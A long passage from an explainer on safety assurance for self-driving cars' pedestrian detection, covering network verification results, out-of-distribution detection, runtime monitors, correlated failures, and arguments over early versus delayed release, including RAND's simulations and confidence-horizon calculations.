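The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. When the inputs can vary only slightly, most units are either active across the whole range or inactive across it, so the solver has few cases to check. This helps explain how the winner could prove all 18 claims about a network of 138 million weights. Transformers are harder to verify because they also multiply varying quantities together, so the solver cannot break them into a few linear pieces. The team that proposed the transformer test made its networks shallow and narrow for this reason,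 and those networks classify only about 60 percent of unaltered pictures correctly.

The traffic sign networks are the closest to what a car needs. Most of their weights are +1 or −1, which suits small, low-power computers. The winner proved none of the 45 claims about them, and in 36 cases it found a slightly altered image that changed the network's answer.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but its accuracy falls. One network in the competition classifies 83.5 percent of small colour pictures correctly, but a solver could prove that the answer stays correct under changes of 2/255 for only 66 percent of the pictures. A network trained for changes of 8/255 classifies 57 percent correctly, and the proven share is 35 percent.

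A proof applies only to the weights the solver examined, so developers need a new one after every retraining. Producing it takes mostly computing time, whereas a hazard analysis takes weeks or months. A new version of the competition's file format lets engineers state claims about two networks at once, so they could in principle prove that a retrained network's output never differs from its predecessor's by more than a stated amount.

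### Errors in the solver

Solvers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the competition organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, while Agate, an early prototype, gave 955, many of them due to a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

A false proof is much harder to detect than a false counterexample, which anyone can expose by running the input through the network. ACT, a tool that finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 claims about the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. The organisers scored them as correct because no tool produced a counterexample. But the test's proposers had already removed the pictures for which an ordinary search finds a counterexample, and they warn that the test may not reveal a tool that claims false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere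 in the competition. The competition could not establish whether all 200 of its proofs are sound.

Arithmetic is another weak point, because many solvers reason about exact numbers while a computer rounds every result. Close to a limit, the network can satisfy the requirement in exact arithmetic but break it on a particular chip. The organisers handled this by fixing one version of one reference program, which makes the scoring repeatable but does not show how the network will behave on the car's own computer.

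As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want solvers to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check, so that reviewers would not need to trust the solver. This would matter for a tool such as Vibecheck, whose makers had an AI programming assistant, Claude Code, write it over two months. Vibecheck took second place with no recorded errors.

### Pixels and pedestrians

For an image network, engineers usually prove local robustness. They take one image, allow every pixel value to change slightly, and prove that the network's answer stays the same. Even an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each can stay as it is or move one step up or down, the proof covers about 10^1,465 images.

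To a person, all the altered versions covered by the proof look like the same photograph. If the pedestrian takes one step, some pixels change from the colour of a coat to the colour of the road, which is far outside the allowed range, so the proof no longer applies. The proof also guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same across the altered versions, even if that answer is wrong. A network that overlooks a wheelchair user in the original may be proven to overlook her in every altered version.

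Engineers have tried to describe more natural changes. The indoor recognition test covers images from a moving camera, but the camera turns only 0.00025 degrees or moves about a hundredth of a millimetre, the distance a car at 30 miles an hour travels in less than a millionth of a second.

Another test in the competition uses a generator, a network that draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance. The solver checks whether a second network estimates the distance correctly in every picture the generator can draw within a small range of settings. The winning solver proved 8 of the 21 claims and refuted 12. These claims are about vehicles and distances rather than pixels, but they cover only scenes that the generator draws. Engineers still need evidence that real roads look like those scenes, just as they need evidence that simulated miles resemble real driving.

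Each case lacks a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, which a solver needs to specify the set of inputs. A test called YOLO instead uses claims about small pixel changes to single photographs. It runs a simplified object detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels, and each claim is that at least one box still finds the same object after the changes. The winner proved 66 of the 72 claims.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

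Since no proof covers every image, developers try to make the system detect images unlike its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several cases, using a detector of European traffic signs as an example. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the developers may have too few pictures of it. A network may also fail to learn a sign in its training images because of choices the developers made in training.

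An out-of-distribution detector scores each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A simple score is the network's confidence in its top class. Suppose a network gives car, cyclist and pedestrian the raw values 5, 2 and 0. The usual way to convert these to percentages is to raise e to each value and divide by the total, which gives car 95 percent. An unfamiliar object might get 2, 1.5 and 1, which gives the top class only 51 percent, and the detector flags it.

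The weakness is that the percentages always add up to 100 over the known classes. If those are car, cyclist and pedestrian, the network has to divide the 100 percent among them even when it sees a fallen tree, and nothing in training prevents it from giving one of them a high value. Other detectors therefore measure how far the network's internal values are from those produced by the training images. This can catch a Chinese sign or a rare one. It is less likely to catch a sign that the network saw in training but failed to learn, because some training images produced similar values.

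Subtle changes are harder to notice than large ones. Suppose the scores of familiar images follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Very different images, such as indoor photographs, average 4 with the same spread. Images from dusk average 1.

| Familiar images wrongly flagged | Indoor images flagged | Dusk images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 99 percent | 26 percent |
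| 0.01 percent | 61 percent | 0.3 percent |

With a camera that takes ten images a second, the detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds at the first threshold and about every 17 minutes at the second. A car that stopped at every alarm would need the second threshold or a stricter one, and its detector would then flag almost no dusk images. Test results also depend heavily on which images the testers chose as unfamiliar. A detector that separates road scenes from indoor photographs almost perfectly may be useless for the changes a car will meet.

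A lasting change is easier to detect. If the detector averages the scores of 100 independent images, chance moves the average by only about 0.1, so a shift in the average from 0 to 1 is obvious. Consecutive images are not independent, so a real detector would need more of them. Averaging can reveal that night has fallen or that a camera has become blurred, but it does not help detect an unusual pedestrian who appears in only a few images before the car reaches them.

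Hodge and colleagues call the first kind of change a covariate shift. The mix of inputs changes, but the correct answer for each input does not, so a person seen at night should still be classified as a person. Besides weather and darkness, the causes they list include a loose camera mount, a program that reads Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius, and bias in collecting the data, since some dangerous situations are too risky or expensive to record.

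### Estimating performance by situation

When developers can name the change, they can measure its effect directly. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate estimate for each. It uses the same subjective logic as the earlier work on traffic cones, so each estimate has its own uncertainty.

YOLOv12, a current object detector, was trained on BDD100K, a large public collection of road traffic images. In images it had not seen, it found 16,101 of the 24,650 people, or 65 percent, though the rate varied widely within that total.

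| Situation | People in the images | People found | Estimated chance of finding a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65 percent |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65 percent |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58 percent |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25 percent |

The last estimate is slightly higher than 5 out of 22 because the method starts from an even chance and moves away from it as evidence arrives. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8 to 45 percent, even if the 22 were independent cases. Even the top of that range is below the 65 percent for clear days.

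The detector misses about a third of people in clear daylight, but that count includes people who are far away or mostly hidden. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that they count these misses the same as a miss of someone close by. The 65 percent figure therefore does not measure how often the car would detect a person in its path, and a safety case would need figures for people within braking distance.

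The estimates also depend on correct weather labels. When the team deliberately moved some clear-day results into the foggy group, even small amounts visibly raised the estimate. By the team's formula, moving 1 percent of the clear-day people would raise it from 25 to about 51 percent. A developer who sorts images by weather automatically could make this error without noticing.

Finer divisions leave most situations with few examples or none. The test images contained one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. The method also cannot estimate performance in a situation that nobody defined, so categories of weather and light would not reveal that a detector misses wheelchair users.

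### A simple checker beside a complex network

If engineers cannot show that the network is reliable enough, they can limit the harm it can do. In an arrangement called Simplex, a complex controller, such as the network, runs beside a simple one that engineers have verified thoroughly. The engineers work out in advance the states from which the simple controller can always bring the system back to safety, and the simple controller takes over when the system reaches the edge of that set. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

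The safety argument then depends mainly on the simple part, along with the sensors and the switch between the controllers. Keeping that part simple matters because proofs about ordinary software take a lot of work. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Certified Control*. The operating system core seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and verifying it took 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

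Simplex works in aircraft because the hard part is control, and instruments measure speed and height fairly directly. In a car, the hard part is perception, and a monitor cannot determine whether the car should brake without information about what is on the road. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, does not intervene when nothing is wrong, and prevents collisions in a wide range of normal conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor cannot meet all three requirements in a car.

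Snow shows why it is hard to make a runtime monitor both reliable and simple enough to verify. Suppose a monitor uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. If the monitor brakes whenever a few beams bounce back from nearby, snowflakes will trigger it. If it waits until a tenth of the beams do so, it will miss a motorcycle that reflects fewer. A program that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles could solve this, but it would probably be too complex to verify.

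Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the company Mobileye, gives up the verification of perception. One rule sets the minimum gap to the car in front:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's speed, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes the worst plausible case, in which the rear car accelerates at rate a while responding and then brakes only at rate b, and the front car brakes as hard as possible, at rate B. For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, with a response time of half a second and with a, b and B equal to 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the rule requires a gap of about 83 metres.

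Engineers can easily verify a program that calculates this gap, but the program takes the other car's distance and speed from the same perception system used to drive the car. If the perception system reports a vehicle at 90 metres when it is at 70, the check passes. If it misses a pedestrian, there is no distance to check. Jackson and colleagues expect such a system to intervene at the right times, but not to be verifiable as a whole.

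Their own proposal, certified control, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with the route through a maze. The complex system must send the monitor a certificate with each proposed action. To continue along a lane, it sends a selection of lidar readings that show the lane is clear. Each reading is physical evidence that nothing blocked the beam between the sensor and the point where it bounced back. The sensor signs its readings digitally, so the complex system can choose among them but cannot invent any.

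The monitor checks the signatures and whether the readings cover the lane densely enough. If the readings lie no more than 10 centimetres apart, any solid object more than 10 centimetres wide and high would have blocked at least one beam. The complex system may use any method to leave out snowflakes, including a neural network, because a mistake in that step produces too few valid readings. The monitor then rejects the certificate and the car brakes, so a perception error that could have caused a collision causes an unnecessary stop instead.

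Jackson and colleagues built the lidar version on a race car and formally verified the checker. The safety argument still depends on the sensors and brakes working correctly. A certificate that the lane is clear also covers only what is in the lane now, so it would be valid even if a child on the kerb were about to run out.

Every monitor also needs a safe fallback. Hard braking on a motorway is one of the two hazards from the original braking function, so a monitor that brakes too readily creates the danger it is meant to prevent. Handing control to the driver is little better, because people who watch an automatic system for a long time lose concentration. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

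### Why the miss rates do not multiply

Suppose a car meets a million hazards, such as a person in the road. The network misses 1,000 of them, or 0.1 percent, and the monitor misses 10,000, or 1 percent. If the misses are independent, the monitor also misses about 1 percent of the 1,000 hazards that the network missed, which leaves about 10 that both miss.

Now suppose the network and the monitor use the same camera, and in 500 of the 1,000 cases the network missed the person because low sun had blinded the camera. The monitor then misses all 500 of those and about 1 percent of the other 500, or 5. Both therefore miss the person in about 505 cases, roughly 50 times the 10 expected if their errors were independent, although the network still misses 0.1 percent of all hazards and the monitor 1 percent.

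Separate sensors do not fully solve this. Suppose 10,000 of the hazards occur in fog, where the network misses 500 of them and the monitor misses 4,000. In clear weather, the network misses another 500 and the monitor another 6,000. Even if the two fail independently within each kind of weather, about 200 hazards in fog and 3 in clear weather get past both.

| Relation between the two channels | Hazards that both miss, per million |
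|---|---|
| Independent | 10 |
| Separate sensors, both worse in fog | 203 |
| Shared camera, blinded in half of the network's misses | 505 |
| Monitor misses everything the network misses | 1,000 |

These differences could decide whether the car is safer than a human driver. If the car met one such hazard every 100 miles, and crashed whenever both channels missed the hazard, the table would give its crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the United States have about 190 reported crashes over that distance, by RAND's benchmark. The car would crash far less often than human drivers if its two channels were independent, and far more often if they shared the camera.

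The correct combined miss rate is the network's miss rate multiplied by the share of the network's misses that the monitor also misses. In the shared-camera example, that share is about 50 percent, not 1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the share is below 1 percent, testers would need about 300 hazards that the network missed and the monitor caught, with no hazards missed by both. If the network misses one hazard in 1,000, finding those 300 would take about 300,000 hazards. Testers can create hazards on a track or in a simulator, but they would also be choosing the weather and light, which largely determine whether the network and monitor fail together.

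Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor a different kind of sensor, such as radar, and by building it without learned components or training it on different data. Jackson and colleagues caution that a second, different implementation adds less confidence than people often assume. Estimates by situation show where both channels are weak, so a developer can keep the car out of those conditions.

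### Claims for the safety case

Each kind of evidence supports a narrow claim, which holds only under conditions that the developer has to justify separately.

| Evidence | Example of a claim | Conditions to justify separately |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a network with physical inputs | For every state in this range, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | The sensors measure the state accurately; the solver is correct; the onboard computer gives the same results |
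| Proof about an image network | For each of these 500 photographs, no change of up to 1/255 per pixel alters the answer | The photographs represent the road, and larger changes do not matter |
| Out-of-distribution test | The detector flags 95 percent of these unfamiliar images, with one false alarm in 10,000 | The unfamiliar inputs on the road resemble the test images |
| Estimates by situation | In rain at night, the detector finds at least half of the people | The weather labels are right, and each situation is uniform enough for one figure |
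| Verified monitor | The car brakes unless valid readings show a clear lane | The sensors work, and braking is a safe response |

Researchers have mostly developed these methods separately. Tambon and colleagues reviewed work from 2015 to 2020, treating verification as a separate topic from uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection, and called for more links between such fields. A safety case for the pedestrian function needs those links. For instance, a developer might prove that the monitor's checker is correct, test its sensors in each kind of weather, and use an out-of-distribution detector to stop the car when conditions differ from the tests.

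The developer would also have to claim that the network and the monitor seldom miss the same hazard. Logs from ordinary driving are weak evidence for this because, as with the traffic cones, a hazard that both miss leaves no record unless a third sensor or a person reviewing the video notices it.

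## Whether releasing earlier saves lives

Tests, documents, proofs and monitors all leave some doubt about how often a car with a learned pedestrian detector will kill someone. Much of that doubt concerns rare events, which only a large fleet drives far enough to encounter. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a cyclic dependency in which developers can resolve the uncertainty only by deploying, but cannot justify deploying while the uncertainty is so large.

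They imagine a developer who simulates 10 billion miles, builds the simulations from 100 million miles of recorded driving, and checks them with 10 million miles of road tests. Suppose there are 50 kinds of dangerous event, each happening on average once in 100 million miles. By chance, about 18 of them would be missing from the recordings, and probably from the simulations too. In service, the car would meet one of those 18 about every 5.5 million miles. If one in ten of these encounters killed someone, they alone would cause a death every 55 million miles, whereas human drivers in the United States have one about every 90 million. The road tests would include about two of these encounters, probably without a death.

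Safety engineers traditionally assume that the first unit sold is safe enough and will need no changes apart from the occasional recall. Koopman and Wagner doubt that any practical amount of testing could justify this assumption for a car that relies on machine learning.

### RAND's simulation of early and late release

If uncertainty remains however long a developer waits, the harm caused by waiting matters. The best-known estimate of that harm is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 simulation study for RAND by Nidhi Kalra, a co-author of *Driving to Safety*, and David Groves. It compares releasing cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises the study and sets out two of its 500 scenarios.

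| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10 percent safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year in which the cars are about 90 percent safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80 percent of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved in the United States by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing autonomous vehicles earlier saved more lives over the long term in every scenario examined in one report. Over roughly the first 15 years, it did better in "nearly all conditions", as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

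Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the user supplies assumptions about how quickly people will buy the cars, how quickly the cars will improve, how much traffic will grow, how safe ordinary cars will be and whether cars already sold can be upgraded. The model then calculates the resulting deaths. The 500 scenarios therefore show that the conclusion holds under many combinations of assumptions, but nobody has evidence for any particular combination.

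A rough reconstruction shows which assumptions matter most. It assumes 40,000 road deaths a year, no growth in traffic, and straight-line increases in adoption and safety between the dates in the table. Early release then saves about 840,000 lives by 2070, and waiting saves about 430,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, whose scenario includes growing traffic, but the ratio is almost the same. About 57,000 of the 840,000 lives, or 7 percent, are saved in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving. Nearly all the benefit comes later, because adoption started 20 years sooner.

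The result depends little on how fast people adopt the later cars. If nearly perfect cars took only 10 years to reach 80 percent of miles driven, waiting would save about 720,000 lives in the reconstruction, still fewer than early release would. The result depends much more on how much the early cars improve. If they stayed 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would save only about 96,000 lives. They would have to become at least 46 percent safer than human drivers to save more lives than waiting.

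RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, which develops autonomous vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car. It states that neither he nor the companies influenced the report. The study was peer reviewed, and RAND paid for it with gifts and its own income.

The early scenario is out of date, because consumers could not buy a driverless car in 2020. Some evidence now supports its premise that a car can be better than human drivers while still far from perfect. Carrier Management (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The study counted only crashes that people would normally report to the police, and the institute's president said it showed an advantage "on a limited scale".

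### The arithmetic in favour of taking risks

An undated essay, *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, goes further than RAND and estimates that a year's delay would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 more deaths in the United States. Its argument depends on developers testing over far fewer miles than mature cars later drive.

The essay imagines a car that kills one person per million miles, 80 times the rate of human drivers. Over 100 million miles of testing, it kills 100 people. Once mature, the cars replace a trillion miles of human driving each year and reduce the annual deaths on those miles from 12,500 to 2,000. By these figures, the 100 deaths would be worth accepting if the testing brought the mature cars forward by only four days.

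The essay does not recommend testing such a car. Its author concedes that the deaths would be a pure loss if nobody ever built a car safer than a human driver, and that public anger after a fatal crash could slow development. He also argues that companies should pay for a safety driver wherever that reduces the risk without slowing progress. This last point weakens the calculation, because the alternative to reckless testing is usually careful testing. A developer has to show that accepting the additional deaths would save time compared with driving the same miles under supervision. The essay treats Waymo as too cautious and Uber as too careless, but Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian, had to stop its tests.

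### When safety at release is uncertain

Koopman and Wagner point out that RAND's study assumed perfect knowledge of how safe the cars are at release. In practice, a developer has only an estimate, which may be wrong.

Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, and a new fleet of self-driving cars would drive 10 billion miles a year. Human drivers would cause 100 deaths over that distance. The developer thinks the car is probably twice as safe as a human driver, which would save 50 lives a year. But it might have an undiscovered weakness that makes it four times as dangerous as a human driver, which would add 300 deaths a year. The table shows the average number of lives saved over two years under different policies, assuming that a dangerous car stays off the road once the developer has withdrawn or rejected it.

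| Policy | One chance in ten that the car is dangerous | One chance in five |
|---|---|---|
| Release the whole fleet and never withdraw it | 30 | −40 |
| Release the whole fleet; withdraw a dangerous car after a year | 60 | 20 |
| Release the whole fleet; withdraw a dangerous car after a month | 88 | 75 |
| Release a tenth of the fleet for a year, then decide | 47 | 38 |
| Wait a year for tests that settle the question, then decide | 45 | 40 |
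| Wait a year, learn nothing, then decide | 15 | 0 |

Waiting saves more lives than releasing the whole fleet if the chance that the car is dangerous is high enough, tests during the delay can reveal the danger, and the developer would be slow to withdraw the car. With these figures, releasing the whole fleet causes more deaths than it prevents in the first year, on average, once the chance that the car is dangerous exceeds one in seven. At one in five, the car is still most likely to be twice as safe as a human driver, but waiting for good tests saves 40 lives on average, while releasing the whole fleet and taking a year to withdraw a dangerous car saves only 20.

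Waiting without learning anything is the worst policy in the first column and saves nobody in the second. This is the best argument for early release, because developers may have no test left that would show whether the car is good or dangerous. A smaller first release does almost as well as the ideal tests and works without such a test. Its fleet would drive a billion miles in the year and cause about 5 deaths if the car is good or about 40 if it is dangerous, so developers could tell which it is from the records. If the car is dangerous, this release would cause 30 more deaths than human drivers, compared with 300 if the whole fleet were on the road.

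Withdrawing a dangerous car after a month gives the best result in both columns, but that result is an average. If the car were dangerous, about 33 people would die in that month, compared with 8 with human drivers, and the developer would learn of the danger from those deaths. The result also depends on how quickly a company notices a problem and admits it.

Public reaction can also reverse the result. Suppose that after a dangerous release, the government kept a repaired version off the road for three extra years, and that this version would have saved 50 lives a year. With a one in ten chance of a dangerous car, the expected loss is 15 lives, which cancels the first year's expected gain from releasing the whole fleet. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the right threshold probably lay between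 slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

The chance of a hidden weakness decides most of these comparisons, but nobody can measure it. It is a judgement, like the assessor's starting confidence in conservative Bayesian inference, and a developer who wants to release will tend to choose a low number.

### From positive risk balance to positive trust balance

The condition that an automated car should harm fewer people than human drivers do is called positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace it to an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry. In 2017 the commission wrote that licensing automated systems was not justifiable unless it promised to reduce harm compared with human driving. The commission accepted that some unavoidable risk could remain in a system that met this condition.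 The German car industry has since used the idea as its main guide to acceptable safety.

The result depends on the baseline, as the differences between US states suggest. A new robotaxi driving on quiet streets in fair weather would compare well with a national average that includes drunk drivers, snow and old cars.

Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which other equipment hides the danger of the automation. A new car may crash less than the average car because it has automatic emergency braking, even if switching on the automated driving makes it crash more. They cite an analysis of one driver assistance feature in which the adjusted crash rate was 11 percent higher with the feature on than off, though the cars still did better than the national fleet. A fair test of the automation would compare the same car with the feature on and off.

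Developers cannot confirm before release that an automated vehicle will cause fewer deaths than human drivers (a positive risk balance), because doing so would take too many miles of testing. Koopman and Wagner therefore propose a different condition for release, positive trust balance. Under it, the developer must have good evidence that the expected risk is acceptable, and must commit to reducing the remaining uncertainty once the vehicles are in service.

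- Validation before release. The developer does as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable, and accepts that this will leave wide error bars.
- Engineering rigour. Ordinary software follows established standards such as ISO 26262, and the team follows the best known practice for machine learning, such as keeping the safety test data out of training.
- Feedback from operation. The developer monitors safety performance indicators, investigates every incident, including near misses, and corrects the causes before people die.
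- Safety culture. The company is open about problems and does not use the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse for neglecting practices that are well established.

In the numerical example, the number of lives saved depends mostly on how quickly feedback gets a dangerous car withdrawn. Withdrawing it after a month saves far more lives than withdrawing it after a year. Near misses could shorten the time to withdrawal further if they are much more common than deaths and have the same causes. A car whose detector overlooks wheelchair users would probably come close to hitting several before it killed one. But a near miss, like a missed traffic cone, is recorded only if a person or system detects it.

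The proposal contains no numbers for how wide the error bars may be at release or how many near misses should stop the fleet. The developer also makes most of the judgements about whether it has met the four conditions, and an outsider can check a test report much more easily than a safety culture. Koopman and Wagner rely on a safety case to make these judgements visible, but a critic needs access to the safety case to challenge it.

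Some developers of general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, make a similar case for releasing models gradually, arguing that real users reveal problems that internal tests miss. This argument is harder to check than the one for cars, because cars have a baseline in deaths per mile and there is no equivalent for a model that people use for thousands of different tasks. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published.

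### Who bears the risk

Releasing a system can reduce total deaths while increasing the risk to some people. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis whose passengers never die but which triple the risk to pedestrians. In 2022, 7,522 pedestrians died in the United States. Tripling that gives about 22,600 deaths, still far below the present total of about 40,000 road deaths. Judged by net lives saved, this would be a great success, but people who could not afford the taxis would face three times the danger on foot.

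Smaller design choices can shift risk in the same way. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) gives the example of an automated car travelling between a large truck and a small car. To minimise total harm, the automated car would keep closer to the small car, because a collision with it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would then have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, without having agreed to it.

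Koopman proposes several separate requirements instead of a single total. A self-driving car should be no worse than human drivers on average, should not substantially raise the risk for any identifiable group, should obey the rules of the road, and should meet industry safety standards, among other conditions. Doing well on one requirement cannot make up for failing another. He thinks the release of a car that meets them all should not wait for further improvement.

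Supporters of early release can fairly object to these limits. A rule that no group may be worse off could delay a car that would reduce total deaths, and Koopman accepts that meeting the other conditions may at first save somewhat fewer lives. Checking each group also takes more driving than checking the total. Wheelchair users make up a small share of the people killed on the road, so a fleet would have to drive many times the usual mileage before anyone could tell whether it was safer for them. Applying the rule strictly would bring back the circular problem for each group separately.

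A related objection concerns consent. A patient chooses to take a new drug, and aircraft rarely kill people on the ground, but a driverless car can kill a pedestrian who never chose to take part. The essay in favour of aggressive development acknowledges this difference and says outsiders deserve special attention. Koopman and Widen add that early release can transfer risk from future road users to present ones, who face more danger so that later cars can be safer. They call such a decision ethically controversial, and it also raises the question of how much to discount future benefits that may never arrive.

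Defenders of early release can reply that pedestrians do not consent to human drivers either. Societies license teenagers, who drive worse than average, because they improve by driving. If a car is expected to be safer for pedestrians than the driver it replaces, delaying its release also exposes them to a risk they did not choose. The consent objection is therefore weakest for RAND's car, which is known to be 10 percent safer, provided that pedestrians share the benefit. It is much stronger when a release is expected to raise the risk to pedestrians and is justified by what the developer will learn.

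The comparison with teenagers is also limited because young drivers are a small minority and make mistakes independently. Koopman and Widen note that a fleet shares one computer driver, so a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could cause many serious crashes at once.

### Building before testing ends

Early release is hard to defend if a developer promises later improvements instead of doing work it could have done before release. Koopman and Wagner explicitly rule out setting low testing goals on the ground that updates will fix the faults. Companies still have an incentive to do this, because ignoring a fault now costs them less if they can correct it later.

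Weapons programmes offer some evidence on what happens to such promises. The US Defense Department began buying F-35 fighter aircraft in large numbers while contractors were still developing and testing them, an overlap known as concurrency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the aircraft every year. GAO reported in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018) that the department planned to approve full-rate production in October 2019 and resolve some critical deficiencies afterwards, although department policy was generally to resolve them first. Programme officials replied that it was reasonable to fix some of them during production.

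The tests took much longer than planned, partly because of delays in building a simulator, but the purchases continued. In a report quoted by Defense One (2022), GAO said that the F-35 programme was years behind schedule while it bought up to 152 aircraft a year. The auditors warned that every aircraft built before the end of operational testing raised the risk of expensive retrofits. They also calculated that the department would own a third of the F-35s it planned to buy before deciding that the aircraft was ready for full production, according to FLYING's *Snowballing Delays In F-35 Development Lead To Increased DOD Risk, GAO Says*. GAO later recorded that the programme reached full-rate production only in March 2024.

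GAO called concurrency a significant contributor to many of the F-35 programme's problems, but the estimated direct cost was a small part of the overrun. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Modernization Program At Risk of Repeating F-35 Acquisition Mistakes, GAO Says* reports a Defense Department estimate from April 2016 that concurrency had cost nearly $2 billion, less than 2 percent of the $104 billion by which the programme then exceeded its original estimate. The concurrency estimate came from the department that had chosen to overlap the work, and it predates eight more years of production before the approval.

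GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) also criticises slow, linear programmes, because every month of delay leaves soldiers with older equipment, and it does not argue for finishing all development before anything enters use. It reports that leading companies overlap design, testing and production, and improve a product in small steps. They reconsider the plan at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have validated a basic version. By contrast, the US Navy ordered six frigates before it had finished their basic and functional design, and later cancelled four. The Army produced nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that did not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage.

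Rushing a programme can also delay it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some fast-track programmes had started with immature technology, which slowed delivery. GAO recommended that such programmes use mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the department agreed.

These cases are measured in money and time, not deaths. GAO also chose many of them as examples of waste, so they cannot be used to estimate how often overlap succeeds. Repairs differ too, because a car company can send new software to its whole fleet overnight, while an aircraft may need new parts. Overlap is therefore cheaper for cars, unless the weakness is in a camera or another sensor that only a workshop can replace. But a retrofit cannot help someone the car has already hit, and the number of people exposed to an undiscovered fault grows with the fleet, as the number of unfinished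 aircraft did.

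## How fast a deployment can be widened

The usual argument for widening a deployment in steps is that each stretch without an accident is a reason to trust the next one. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post responding to RAND's mileage calculation, suggests that developers learn all they can with safety drivers, test tracks and simulators, then run cars without safety drivers on a trial basis and monitor them closely. Cars with early incidents would go back to testing on a track or with a safety driver.

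This argument leaves open how much further driving a clean record justifies. After 1,000 kilometres without an accident, a developer might be confident about the next 100, 1,000 or 10,000 kilometres. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out an answer in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*.

### The confidence horizon

RAND asked how many miles it takes to establish a car's accident rate. Bishop and colleagues have a more modest aim, which is to estimate the chance that a fleet completes a limited amount of future driving without causing an accident. Their confidence horizon is how much farther the fleet can drive before confidence that it will cause no accident falls below a required level.

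The calculation starts before any driving, when the assessor assigns a probability P that the self-driving function has no fault that could cause an accident. The remaining probability, 1 − P, covers every case in which it has such a fault, and the assessor doesn't have to say how faulty it might be. As in other forms of conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor uses whichever assumption gives the lowest confidence.

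Let x be the chance that a faulty car completes its past driving without an accident, and let the future driving be k times as long as the past driving. If the risk per mile stays the same, the chance that the car completes both without an accident is x^(k+1). For example, if x is 0.7 and k is 2, the chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34.

Before any driving, the chance of a clean past is P + (1 − P)x, and the chance of a clean past and a clean future is P + (1 − P)x^(k+1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of a clean future once the past has turned out clean:

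confidence = (P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Because x is unknown, the assessor uses the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest confidence. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that the car has no dangerous fault and wants it to drive five times as far as it already has.

| Chance that a faulty car completes the past driving (x) | Confidence in no accident over the next five times the distance |
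|---|---|
| 0.30 | 96.8 percent |
| 0.50 | 94.9 percent |
| 0.69 | 94.0 percent |
| 0.90 | 96.3 percent |

The lowest confidence is 94 percent, matching the 0.94 that Bishop and colleagues give. Very bad cars do little to lower it because they would probably have crashed already, and nearly safe cars do little because they probably won't crash in the future either. Spreading the doubt over several kinds of faulty car can't lower the confidence further.

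After a million miles without an accident, the worst case is a car that causes one about every 2.7 million miles. Such a car had a 69 percent chance of completing the first million miles without an accident, but has only a 16 percent chance of completing the next five million without one. The clean record reduces the assessor's doubt about the car only from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

### How much the starting confidence matters

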